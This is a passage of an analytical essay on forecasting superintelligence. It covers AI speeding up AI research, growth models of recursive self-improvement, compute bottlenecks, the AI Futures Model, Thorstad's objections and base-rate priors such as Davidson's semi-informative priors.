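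The criticism about impossible tasks seems the most serious. People at work sometimes ask for things that no one could do, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea is wrong. METR's tests contain few such tasks, and even a modest number would greatly shorten the 80 percent horizon. In the earlier invented example, the model with a 16-hour horizon had an 80 percent horizon of 3.2 hours. With no change in the model's ability, that would fall to 1.4 hours if 10 percent of its tasks were impossible, and to less than 14 minutes if 18 percent were. At 20 percent, the model would have no 80 percent horizon at all.

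Impossible tasks don't as easily explain Naam's other finding, that the gap is growing. OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the test trend predicted. A constant share of impossible tasks would shorten every horizon by the same factor and wouldn't change the growth rate. OpenAI says its researchers have been handing over more ambitious work, which may have raised the share of impossible tasks, but that is speculation.

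The growth rate matters more than the ratio of 33, as it did with the gaps between fields. If real-work horizons grow as fast as test horizons, they trail by five doublings, or 18 months at METR's recent pace. A delay of that length would barely affect a forecast for the 2030s but would be a serious problem for one that expects a SAR in 2027. If real-work horizons grow much more slowly, the tests are a poor guide for forecasting any date. Four months of data from one company are too little to show which is happening.

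### A faster pace or a rising one

AI is speeding up AI research even on the lowest estimate here, Tadepalli's reading of the OpenAI survey, which gives 10 to 12 percent and which he thinks is too low. METR's assessment suggests the effect at Anthropic is probably considerably larger. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speedup by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Their surprise is some evidence that METR wasn't just confirming what its staff already believed. A speedup by a factor of 1.2 to 2 seems the most reasonable reading, with the upper half of that range more likely for Anthropic than for its rivals.

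Doubling the pace of progress would not by itself make superintelligence imminent. If superintelligence was 20 years away at the 2025 pace, it would still take ten years at a constant doubled pace. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a SAR in 2027 depends on the pace continuing to rise, with each gain in AI producing a larger gain in research.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is relevant, but Anthropic redacted the details. Published estimates of the speedup also appear to be rising. Anthropic reported at least 1.5 in September, a later document for a smaller model gave about 1.7, and METR reached 1.9. However, these estimates cover overlapping periods, and the last rise came from adding newer internal models to the calculation. They could reflect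 a pace that is still rising or better measurement of a single increase.

Cotra's argument about easy ideas gives one reason to expect a rise in labor uplift. If each discovery makes the next one harder, Anthropic could have held a doubled pace for a year only if the uplift grew throughout. But this inference depends on AI having caused most of the acceleration. If extra experimental compute caused much of it, Anthropic could have held the pace by adding chips, with little growth in uplift.

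Another assessment in late 2027 could separate these possibilities if Anthropic let METR publish the growth in experimental compute and the tests could still measure differences between the models. METR already warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which could make the index appear to slow even if the research does not.

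## Theoretical models of AI that improves AI

Predicting whether each gain in research speed will produce a larger one requires a theory of how advances in AI affect the speed of further AI research.

### From Good to Chalmers

I. J. Good gave the first well-known version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His argument is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every human at every intellectual activity.
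2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an intelligence explosion would follow.

Good concluded that such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided people could keep it under control. His premises imply that the machine would be a better designer than people are, but not that it could design something better than itself or that each improvement would make the next one easier. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, but nothing in his argument supported that date.

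The philosopher David Chalmers made the argument more careful in *The Singularity* (2010). He distinguished human-level AI, AI+ (more intelligent than the most intelligent human) and AI++ (as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse). In paraphrase, he argued:

1. Absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.
2. Absent defeaters, if there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
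3. Absent defeaters, if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Someone who accepts every premise could therefore still expect superintelligence in 2200. Chalmers separately gave somewhat better than even odds to human-level AI before 2100.

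He supported the second premise by arguing that people will probably build human-level AI by a method they can extend, such as a training method that can use more computing power or better data, unlike ordinary human reproduction. He based the third on the idea that a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. The outcome depends heavily on how large each gain is relative to the one before. If a 10 percent gain in intelligence led to a further gain of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on, intelligence would keep rising but would gain only about 21 percent in total.

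### How much harder the next idea is

Economists who study research have a standard equation for this problem. Let *S* be the level of a company's software, meaning how much its methods get out of a given amount of computing power, and let *R* be its research effort. Then

d*S*/d*t* ∝ *S*^(1−*b*) × *R*^*a*

The exponent *a* measures the return to extra effort. It's usually below 1 because adding researchers leads to more duplicated work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

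While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as the company hires. Once AI does all of it, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so *R* grows with *S*. Replacing *R* with *S* gives a proportional growth rate of *S*^(*a*−*b*), so each doubling of *S* takes 2^(*b*−*a*) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates only if *a*/*b* is greater than 1.

If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.5, keeping a steady pace through one doubling of *S* requires about 78 percent more effort. AI supplies 100 percent more, so each doubling takes only 93 percent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4 months, any number of doublings will take no more than about 60 months in total. If *b* is 0.7 instead, a steady pace requires 124 percent more effort. AI still supplies only 100 percent more, so each doubling takes 7 percent longer than the last.

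The table works this out for several ratios, with *a* held at 0.6 and a first doubling of 4 months.

| *a*/*b* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain | Time for a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 26% shorter | 15 months | 15 months |
| 1.2 | 7% shorter | 30 months | 45 months |
| 1.0 | The same | 40 months | 80 months |
| 0.86 | 7% longer | 56 months | 14 years |
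| 0.4 | 87% longer | 197 years | About 100,000 years |

Whether the ratio is above 1, the usual focus of debates about an intelligence explosion, matters less than one might expect for a forecast of the next five years. A company with a ratio of 0.86 would still get a thousandfold gain in under five years, because the doublings start out fast and lengthen slowly. Nobody knows whether getting from automated research to superintelligence takes closer to a thousandfold or a millionfold gain. If a thousandfold gain is enough, an early date doesn't require an explosion in the strict sense, but if it takes a millionfold gain, the ratio is decisive.

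The ratios in the top and bottom rows both fall within the range of published estimates. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a central estimate of 1.2 for the ratio and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They concluded that fully automated AI research had about a 60 percent chance of fitting more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance of fitting in more than ten. Ege Erdil and two colleagues had earlier estimated a ratio of about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program with good records of many years of improvement. An estimate for one chess program is weak evidence about language models, but it does show that a ratio below 1 is a realistic possibility.

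The range is wide partly because the history contains so little variation. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from the fact that computing power and METR's time horizons have both grown at constant rates since 2019. It models algorithmic progress as driven by spending on compute. That assumption rules out an explosion from software alone. But a model in which researchers' labor drives progress can fit the same smooth curves. Data from a period when a company's labor rose sharply and its compute didn't would help separate the two explanations. Anthropic's last year would be a good candidate if the company published how much compute it uses for experiments.

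It is also unclear what *S* measures. In November 2026, OpenAI published its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that METR calculated this loss had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since the start of the year, while the Epoch index of capabilities showed no comparable acceleration. An economist who used loss for *S* would therefore estimate a very different ratio from one who used the index.

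The equation also assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the research effort, which may not hold if they all lack some ability the work requires. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the supply of human researchers limits progress until AI passes a capability threshold, even when compute is abundant. Better training methods also take time to help, because a company benefits from one only after training a model with it. The AI Futures Project added this delay to its own model in August, in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in that model.

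### When the chips run short

So far, research effort has meant labor alone. AI researchers also need chips on which to run experiments, and a large increase in labor may be of little use if they all wait for the same machines. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) represents this with a constant-elasticity production function, which economists use for any two inputs that can partly replace each other:

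*R* = [*α* × *L*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*) × *C*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

*L* is research labor and *C* is experimental compute, both as multiples of today's level, and *α* is the weight on labor. When *ρ* is negative, neither input can fully make up for a shortage of the other. If *C* stays at 1 while *L* grows without limit, the first term approaches zero, so the maximum is (1 − *α*)^(1/*ρ*).

With *α* at 0.5 and *ρ* at −1, a company with unlimited free researchers would get at most twice the research effort it has now. With *ρ* at −0.2 it would get at most 32 times as much, and as *ρ* approaches zero the maximum grows without limit. Greenblatt's formula, which combines labor and compute as *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, is the case where *ρ* equals zero, so it has no maximum.

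| Research labor | Effort if *ρ* = −1 | Effort if *ρ* = −0.2 | Effort if *ρ* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times today's | 2.0 | 10 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | No limit |

The last two columns are hard to tell apart at ten times today's labor, which is about the highest uplift anyone has reported so far. So a company's research could speed up for a year exactly as Greenblatt's formula predicts and still be heading for a ceiling. The strict case is easier to test. Its maximum of 2 is below the 2.5- to 3-fold speedup in methods that Cotra inferred at Anthropic, so it can be right only if the acceleration was near the low end of METR's range or if Anthropic put a lot more compute into experiments.

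*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute from data on four AI companies, and gets incompatible results from two versions of its model. In the simplest version, labor substitutes for compute easily. In the other, progress depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best model, and labor hardly substitutes for compute.

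Which version is right depends on whether small experiments predict what will happen at full size. Better software reduces the compute needed to run both AI researchers and experiments. If small experiments are predictive, the same chips can run more useful ones every month, and the bottleneck eases as *S* grows. If only near-full-size experiments are informative, it doesn't ease, because the full size keeps growing too. Researchers at the leading companies probably know fairly well which is true of their own work, but they haven't said so publicly in enough detail to settle the question.

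In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that recent growth in capabilities had come mostly from algorithmic progress, and that compute remained "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is a common legal threshold for a frontier model. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that threshold in a single run, but that experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning still take huge amounts of computing power.

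The two halves of the statement are compatible, because final training runs can be modest while the search for better ways of training is enormously expensive. Kaplan's figures are good evidence that software can improve a great deal without much larger training runs. But Anthropic's stock of chips wasn't fixed, so the figures aren't evidence that software can improve this way on a fixed stock, which an explosion from software alone requires. Kaplan was also arguing that compute thresholds are an inadequate way for regulators and companies to measure capability, and low training figures help his case.

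Data may be a bottleneck too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of the public methods and public text collections of 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better methods had made it only 3.7 times as efficient. If progress has come from a growing and better-filtered internet, automated researchers will eventually run out of internet text to filter. Patel and Han don't conclude that this will happen. Their models were tiny by current standards, large models are less sensitive to data quality, and improvements in methods often mattered because they made bigger training runs possible. They also cite Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could be good at filtering data, since the work mostly consists of trying something and checking whether the score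 goes up.

### The AI Futures Model and what surprised it

The AI Futures Model is a more detailed version of the same loop. Coding labor and experimental compute together determine how many experiments a company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each. Research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by taste, and it improves software according to an equation like the one above. Better software then improves AI's coding and taste. The model measures AI's taste in standard deviations from the median human researcher. In the model, AI replaces the company's weakest researchers first, so the company's average taste rises slowly at first and then quickly.

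The hardest number to estimate is how good AI must be before it can take over all the coding. In August the group tried setting it in three ways, using time horizons, company revenue and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It prefers coding uplift. For the simple version of that calculation, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and he thought full automation would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If uplift in August was only 1.3, the date moves to early 2029. If instead the doubling time is 3.5 months, as a corrected reading of Anthropic's staff surveys suggests, the date moves up to November 2027.

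All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging, but the people using the model disagreed much more. After each had chosen his own settings and allowed for other considerations, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. The model makes a forecaster's assumptions explicit and works out what follows from them, but the forecaster still has to choose them.

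Lifland and colleagues later used the estimates in METR's report on Anthropic to derive a 1.7x speedup from AI. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speedup that large by November 2026 had been less than 4 percent in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. By their reading of METR's report, actual progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

They responded by forecasting the SAR afresh in several ways.

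| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labor uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson, assuming a software-only singularity | Some time in 2027 |
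| Keep only those runs of the AI Futures Model that show a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 | Median February 2027 |

The straight-line extrapolation reaches a SAR in 2027 even though it assumes no further acceleration. The forecast of a SAR therefore depends less on the feedback loop than most of the discussion implies, though forecasts of what comes after a SAR depend heavily on the loop. The extrapolation also assumes that progress on tests can be converted into progress in research taste, and METR's own results on designing evaluations are the main reason to doubt that.

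The agreement of six methods on roughly one year is weaker support than it looks, because most of them start from the same acceleration at the same company. If METR's central estimate is too high, nearly all of them give dates that are too early. With an overall speedup of 1.3, which would not have surprised METR, AI accounts for a factor of about 1.2.

The last row needs more care than the others. Filtering a model means running it thousands of times with different settings and discarding every run that doesn't match what happened. This is a sound way to estimate the settings if the model's structure is right. But when a model gives less than a 4 percent chance to an event that then occurs, people should also lose some confidence in its structure. If a rival model gave the event a 20 percent chance, the odds favoring the rival over the first model should rise by a factor of at least five.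 Filtering tests only the settings and leaves the structure unchanged, so the surviving runs may match what happened for the wrong reasons.

Some evidence suggests that they do. In the typical surviving run, AI's research taste in September 2026 already equalled a median researcher's. That fits badly with the weak judgment METR found in its tests and with the modest role that Anthropic's researchers gave AI in the most important parts of training. Lifland and colleagues also found that the predicted date moved later when they kept only the runs that also had a speedup of 1.2 in May. They looked for the cause of the model's error and say they reached no firm conclusion. The February date probably deserves the least weight of the six.

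A miss of this size raises the question of whether such models are worth building. The group had faced that question before, when a blogger called titotal criticised the model behind *AI 2027* for, among other things, a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon took 10 percent less time than the last. Such a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date, for the same reason that the doublings in the example above all fit within 60 months. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters answered that "the alternative to modeling is vibes" and that they had never asked anyone to trust the model completely. That seems right, although it doesn't make the next version accurate. Because they had written their expectations down, they could find out in November that they were wrong and by how much, which people with only a feeling about 2027 or 2040 could not.

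### From AI research to everything else

People who expect a SAR soon still disagree about how long it would then take to reach TED-AI. Mowshowitz gives the common view that a company with a SAR can use it to build better AI, so TED-AI follows quickly. The AI Futures Model likewise treats TED-AI as one more milestone of AI research. Tadepalli points out that people with long timelines reject this assumption.

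Lifland and colleagues' forecast requires a quick step from a SAR to TED-AI. They call a SAR in 2027 "likely", and the middle of their range for TED-AI before 2028 is 50 percent. If "likely" means 70 percent, that midpoint implies that TED-AI arrives by the end of 2027 in about seven out of ten cases where a SAR arrives that year. Even the bottom of their range implies one case in two. If the SAR arrives in the middle of the year, TED-AI has to follow within six months.

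A hypothetical hospital shows why six months might be far too short. Suppose a company wants its AI to become better than the best hospital managers. The results of a reorganisation take about two years to show, and nobody wrote down most of what the managers considered and rejected. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would still have to wait two years. It could learn from a hundred hospitals at once, but if it needs five rounds of trial and error, each depending on the last result, it needs ten years. AI research is different because most experiments finish in hours or weeks and the company owns the machines.

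The natural reply is that the managers didn't have much data either. Someone with a thirty-year career has seen perhaps fifteen such reorganisations through to their results, and has also drawn on some books, some colleagues and a lot of general knowledge. If a person can become a top expert on that, then the data exist, and what AI lacks is the ability to learn from so little. That is a problem in AI research, which a SAR is by definition better at than people are. The company could test its progress without a hospital by leaving a field out of the AI's training and then measuring how fast the AI learns it. Kokotajlo expects a short delay for this reason. The milestone is also a little easier than it sounds, because "virtually all" tasks allows a few fields to lag.

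The reply narrows the disagreement to whether efficient learning is a general skill that researchers can find and test in a datacentre. Human experts start their first job with twenty-odd years of living among people and whatever evolution gave them, and nobody knows how much of their quick learning comes from that. A method that learns hidden games and hidden branches of mathematics very fast might still learn little about which doctors will quietly ignore a new rota. But the text that models already train on contains a great deal about people. There has never been a SAR, so there is no direct evidence yet, and any probability from a quarter to three-quarters that the step takes under a year seems defensible. This concerns what the AI can do, not how soon hospitals would adopt it.

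Superintelligence also has to go beyond what experts know, which in the physical sciences requires laboratory work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates the weight of thinking in research at about 0.7, based on the share of American research spending that goes to labor, and leaves 0.3 for equipment and physical work. If the two combine as in Greenblatt's formula, a thousandfold increase in thinking with no new laboratories multiplies research effort by 1,000^0.7, or 126. If they combine with *ρ* at −1, it multiplies research effort by 3.3. We can't tell from the spending figures which case is right. A reasonable guess is that fields differ, with theoretical physics nearer the first case and drug development nearer the second.

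### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes the most sustained philosophical case against the claim that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, and he thinks its defenders haven't supplied it.

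One of his main reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. He cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), which found that keeping up Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. This is a striking decline in productivity, but in the growth model it favours the other side, because the number of transistors on a chip grew more than a millionfold over the same years. Each doubling therefore required only about 15 percent more effort than the last, which puts *a*/*b* at about 5. For the American economy as a whole, the paper's figures imply a ratio of about 0.3. Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find nearly everywhere, but the question is whether they get harder faster than the number of researchers grows, and the answer varies enormously from one field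 to another.

He also objects that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. Over several decades, the playing strength of chess computers rose roughly linearly while their computing power rose exponentially. If intelligence in general behaves the same way, each doubling of *S* adds a fixed amount of it. Its growth would still accelerate if the ratio is above 1, because the doublings would come faster and faster, and would slow down if the ratio is below 1. The objection therefore makes the explosion less dramatic but doesn't settle whether there will be one. It is a stronger objection to claims that AI will become "a million times smarter", which confuse the software level with what the software can do.

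Thorstad's remaining arguments are that bottlenecks and physical limits will constrain growth. Defenders of the hypothesis can grant both, since no real quantity grows forever, but how much this matters depends on where the limit is. A limit reached after three doublings would mostly refute the hypothesis, while one reached after twenty would come too late to matter to anyone living through the growth. Thorstad doesn't show that the limit is low, and the production function above shows that we can infer little about it from progress so far.

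Thorstad's objections to the positive arguments are more persuasive. Chalmers had suggested that small differences in ability can make large differences in what people design, with Alan Turing and an average person as his example. Thorstad answers that we can't tell from a single comparison between two humans whether the returns hold up over repeated self-improvement. That was a good answer in 2024, when almost nobody had data on AI improving AI. METR has since looked at roughly a year of data from Anthropic and, according to Mowshowitz's summary, saw no strong diminishing returns. This is the right kind of evidence to answer Thorstad, but there isn't much of it so far.

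Even if he is right about his target, superintelligence may not be far off. An AI could greatly exceed the best humans without being orders of magnitude beyond them, and it could arrive through a few years of fast progress that then levels out. In the table of doublings, the company with a ratio of 0.86 never has an intelligence explosion, but it still reaches a thousandfold gain 26 months after the company that does.

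## Historical comparisons and starting probabilities

Thorstad wants strong evidence for an intelligence explosion because he considers it an extraordinary claim. Williams applies the same standard to the broader claim that superintelligence is close, and calls this default scepticism. Very large changes are rare, very fast ones are rarer, and people who expect superintelligence soon are predicting the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years. Someone who has not looked at any evidence about AI should therefore give that prediction a low probability.

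It is hard to say how low the starting probability should be. The test results and company data might be enough to make an early date likely if it is one in twenty, but almost certainly not if it is one in ten thousand. Past transformations were changes in how people live, so their rarity is direct evidence against the claim that superintelligence would remake society within a few years, but much weaker evidence against the claim that a company will build a superintelligence.

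### A probability from the length of the search

Davidson tried to estimate the starting probability in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and who has since heard only how much effort researchers are putting in and that they have not yet built AGI. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

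Davidson treats each year as one attempt, with the same unknown chance of success every time. The mathematician Laplace had a rule for such cases, which he used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It starts from a 50 percent chance of success on the first attempt. For AI this is absurd, because it implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 91 percent chance of building AGI within ten years. Davidson replaces the 50 percent with a number *f*, the chance of success in the first year. After *n* years without success, the chance in the next year is

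1 / (*n* + 1/*f*)

By the end of 2026, researchers will have been trying for 70 years without success. If *f* is 1/300, the chance of success in 2027 is 1/370, or 0.27 percent. Each further year of failure lowers the chance slightly, so the total for the next ten years is 2.6 percent, a little under ten times the chance for 2027.

| First-year chance *f* | Chance in 2027 | Chance in 2027–2031 | Chance in 2027–2036 |
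|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 6.6% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 0.83% | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 0.09% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure greatly reduce the yearly chance of success only if that chance was high to begin with. Under Laplace's rule, it falls from 50 percent to 1.4 percent, but if the starting yearly chance, *f*, is 1/1000, it falls only from 0.1 to 0.093 percent. Decades of failure are therefore a poor argument for a very low probability. To support such a low figure, someone would need to have believed before the search began that it would probably take many centuries. Davidson favours values of *f* between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess, but admits that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

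The other choices matter less, as long as *f* is small. With *f* at 1/100, the ten-year figure rises from 5.6 to 7.4 percent if one starts counting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain first became affordable. Counting effort instead of years makes a bigger difference. When Davidson wrote, the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11 percent a year, while the American research workforce had grown by about 4 percent a year since 1930. A year of AI research might therefore count as several ordinary attempts. If each of the next ten years counts as three, the figure for *f* = 1/300 rises from 2.6 to 7.5 percent.

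Davidson's estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4 percent when he counted years, 8 percent when he counted researchers' work and 15 percent when he counted the computing power of the largest training run. His overall estimate was 8 percent, with a range of 1 to 18 percent. He calculated that it would fall to 4.6 percent if 2025 passed without AGI, as it did. His cautious assumption was that the largest training run in 2036 would cost $100 million, but companies passed that figure years ago. By his method, this means that more attempts have already failed and that more are still to come.

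Davidson also tested a version in which researchers need several independent breakthroughs. It addresses the objection that AI research is nothing like drawing tickets from a lottery, since AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970 because so much had to come first. In this version, the yearly chance starts near zero, rises for some decades and slowly declines. When he kept the chance of success in the first hundred years the same, his 4.2 percent for *f* = 1/300 rose to 5.4 percent with two breakthroughs and 6.9 percent with a hundred. The results stay close because this version includes no information about how many breakthroughs are still missing.

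The method's biggest omission is any evidence about what AI can do. The person in isolation has never heard of ChatGPT or the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Davidson left this out on purpose, because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust using other evidence. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were obviously far from AGI, but in 2026 it more likely makes them too low.

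An example with invented numbers shows how far the evidence could move someone who starts with the 1.3 percent chance of AGI in the next five years. Suppose AI had a 90 percent chance of being as capable as it is now if AGI is that close, and only a 5 percent chance if AGI is further off. Seeing today's AI then multiplies the odds by 18 and raises the 1.3 percent to about 20 percent. If the 5 percent should be 2 percent, the result is 38 percent. So a person can begin as a default sceptic, follow the rules and still end up close to the November forecasters. The result depends mostly on how surprising today's AI would be if AGI were still decades away, which nobody can measure.

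Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, moved a long way from such a starting point. *AI Timelines* cites Davidson's central estimates of 13 percent by 2060 and 20 percent by 2100. After considering expert surveys and comparisons with the brain, Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI at about 50 percent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. His odds for 2060 were almost seven times Davidson's, and he reached them well before any of the results of 2026.

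### Electricity, computers and AI

Davidson's method doesn't cover how a technology spreads once it exists, which is the part of history that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. They call AI a "normal" technology because they expect people to shape and absorb it over decades, not because they think it will be mundane or predictable. Electricity, which changed almost everything, was a normal technology in this sense. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises their reasoning, AI methods, the applications built on them, and the adoption of those applications each advance on a different timescale.

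In slides about the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan gives an example of each stage. Large language models are a method, and a code editor that uses one is an application. Early adoption is individuals using the editor to make simple apps. Adaptation comes next, when organisations, and sometimes laws, change to suit the technology. An interview published by O'Reilly describes adaptation as the slowest stage, with factories as the example. Steam-powered factories had one large central engine, and electrifying them brought little advantage at first. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work.

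Computers followed a similar course. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, about forty years after businesses began buying computers.

These cases are good evidence that superintelligence would take longer to change hospitals and factories than its builders expect. They are weak evidence about when someone will build it, because the long delay in electrifying factories came after engineers had working generators and motors.

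Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that progress in methods has speed limits. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, along with their claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. It also objects to the view, which it attributes to them, that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". Of these disputes, only the one over speed limits bears on when superintelligence might arrive. Old technologies such as generators are of limited help in settling it, because they did not do research on how to improve themselves.

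Narayanan now makes an exception for this possibility. In a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he argued that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement. This qualification is sensible, but it means the comparison with electricity can't show that superintelligence is far off. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how likely such a discontinuity is. The comparison better supports another argument in the keynote, that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

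The evidence from 2026 fits the distinction between methods and adoption quite well. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a meeting of historians that people were taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable", in the same month that Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But someone who expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 would also expect ordinary life to look much the same in 2026, so normal adoption so far does little to distinguish the two views.

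Narayanan and Kapoor have been strict about weak evidence even when it favoured them. When interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, they called this strange and asked how reliable people's evidence could be if one product update changed their view of AI's whole future. People who shortened their timelines in November 2026, largely because of the METR report, could ask themselves the same question.

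### When growth itself sped up

A longer span of history gives sceptics less support, because it includes two changes much bigger than electrification. The economist Robin Hanson estimates that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, about every 900 years after they took up farming, and about every 15 years in the industrial era.

Writers on AI and growth, including Karnofsky, usually call growth "explosive" when the world economy expands by more than 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, output doubles every 2.6 years, which is about six times as fast as the industrial rate on Hanson's figures. That acceleration would be large, but smaller than the previous two on the same measure, since farming sped up growth by a factor of almost 280 and industry by a factor of 60.

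Karnofsky cites *Human Trajectory*, which extrapolates from the long history of economic growth and implies explosive growth by some time between 2043 and 2065. The usual explanation for past acceleration is a loop in which more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output. World growth has not accelerated since the 1960s, probably in large part because families have fewer children as they become richer. This counts against simply extending the earlier trend. But AI could restore the loop, since a company could spend its revenue on more AI systems that do research, without needing the population to grow. The companion study *Explosive Growth* concludes that economics gives no good reason to dismiss transformative AI this century.

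A change "this century" is much easier to argue for than one in the next five years, and even the projected dates are mostly decades later than the forecasts of November 2026. The precedents also show that growth can become much faster, but not that it can do so within a few years. Farming took thousands of years to spread, and industrialisation took generations even in Britain.

There are only two precedents, and the starting probability they support depends on whether we count by years or by technological progress. Two transformations in roughly 10,000 years suggest a 0.1 percent chance of another in any five-year period. Davidson thinks it makes more sense to count by technological progress, because a modern year contains far more of it than an ancient one. On that basis he puts the chance of a transformative development at no more than about 1 in 130 a year, or just under 4 percent in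 five years, which is almost forty times the first estimate.

### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose a doctor wants to estimate the chance that a 60-year-old patient who smokes and runs marathons will live to 80. Statistics for 60-year-olds, for smokers and for marathon runners give three different answers, and even if all three are accurate, the doctor may not know which to use. A class of marathon-running smokers aged 60 would fit the patient better but might contain only a few people. If the doctor keeps adding details, the class will eventually contain only the patient and provide no statistics.

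In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that this problem isn't limited to theories that define probability as a frequency, as many people think, but also affects other theories that offer real guidance about what to believe. In his view, there is no single probability that the patient lives to 80, because a probability is always relative to some condition, such as being a smoker. That resolves one puzzle, but Hájek concedes that a practical problem remains, because the doctor still has to decide which condition to use.

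AI forecasters face a severe form of the practical problem. Davidson, whose report Hájek reviewed before publication, doesn't claim to have solved it. He draws a rough value or limit for *f* from each of four reference classes and weighs them by judgment. The last column of the table shows what the formula gives for his values after 70 years of failure.

| Reference class | First-year chance *f* | How informative Davidson finds it | AGI in 2027–2036 |
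|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | Most | 2.6% to 7.8% |
| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat | Below 4.8% |
| High-impact technology that a field was trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly | Below 5.6% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least | 4.0% |

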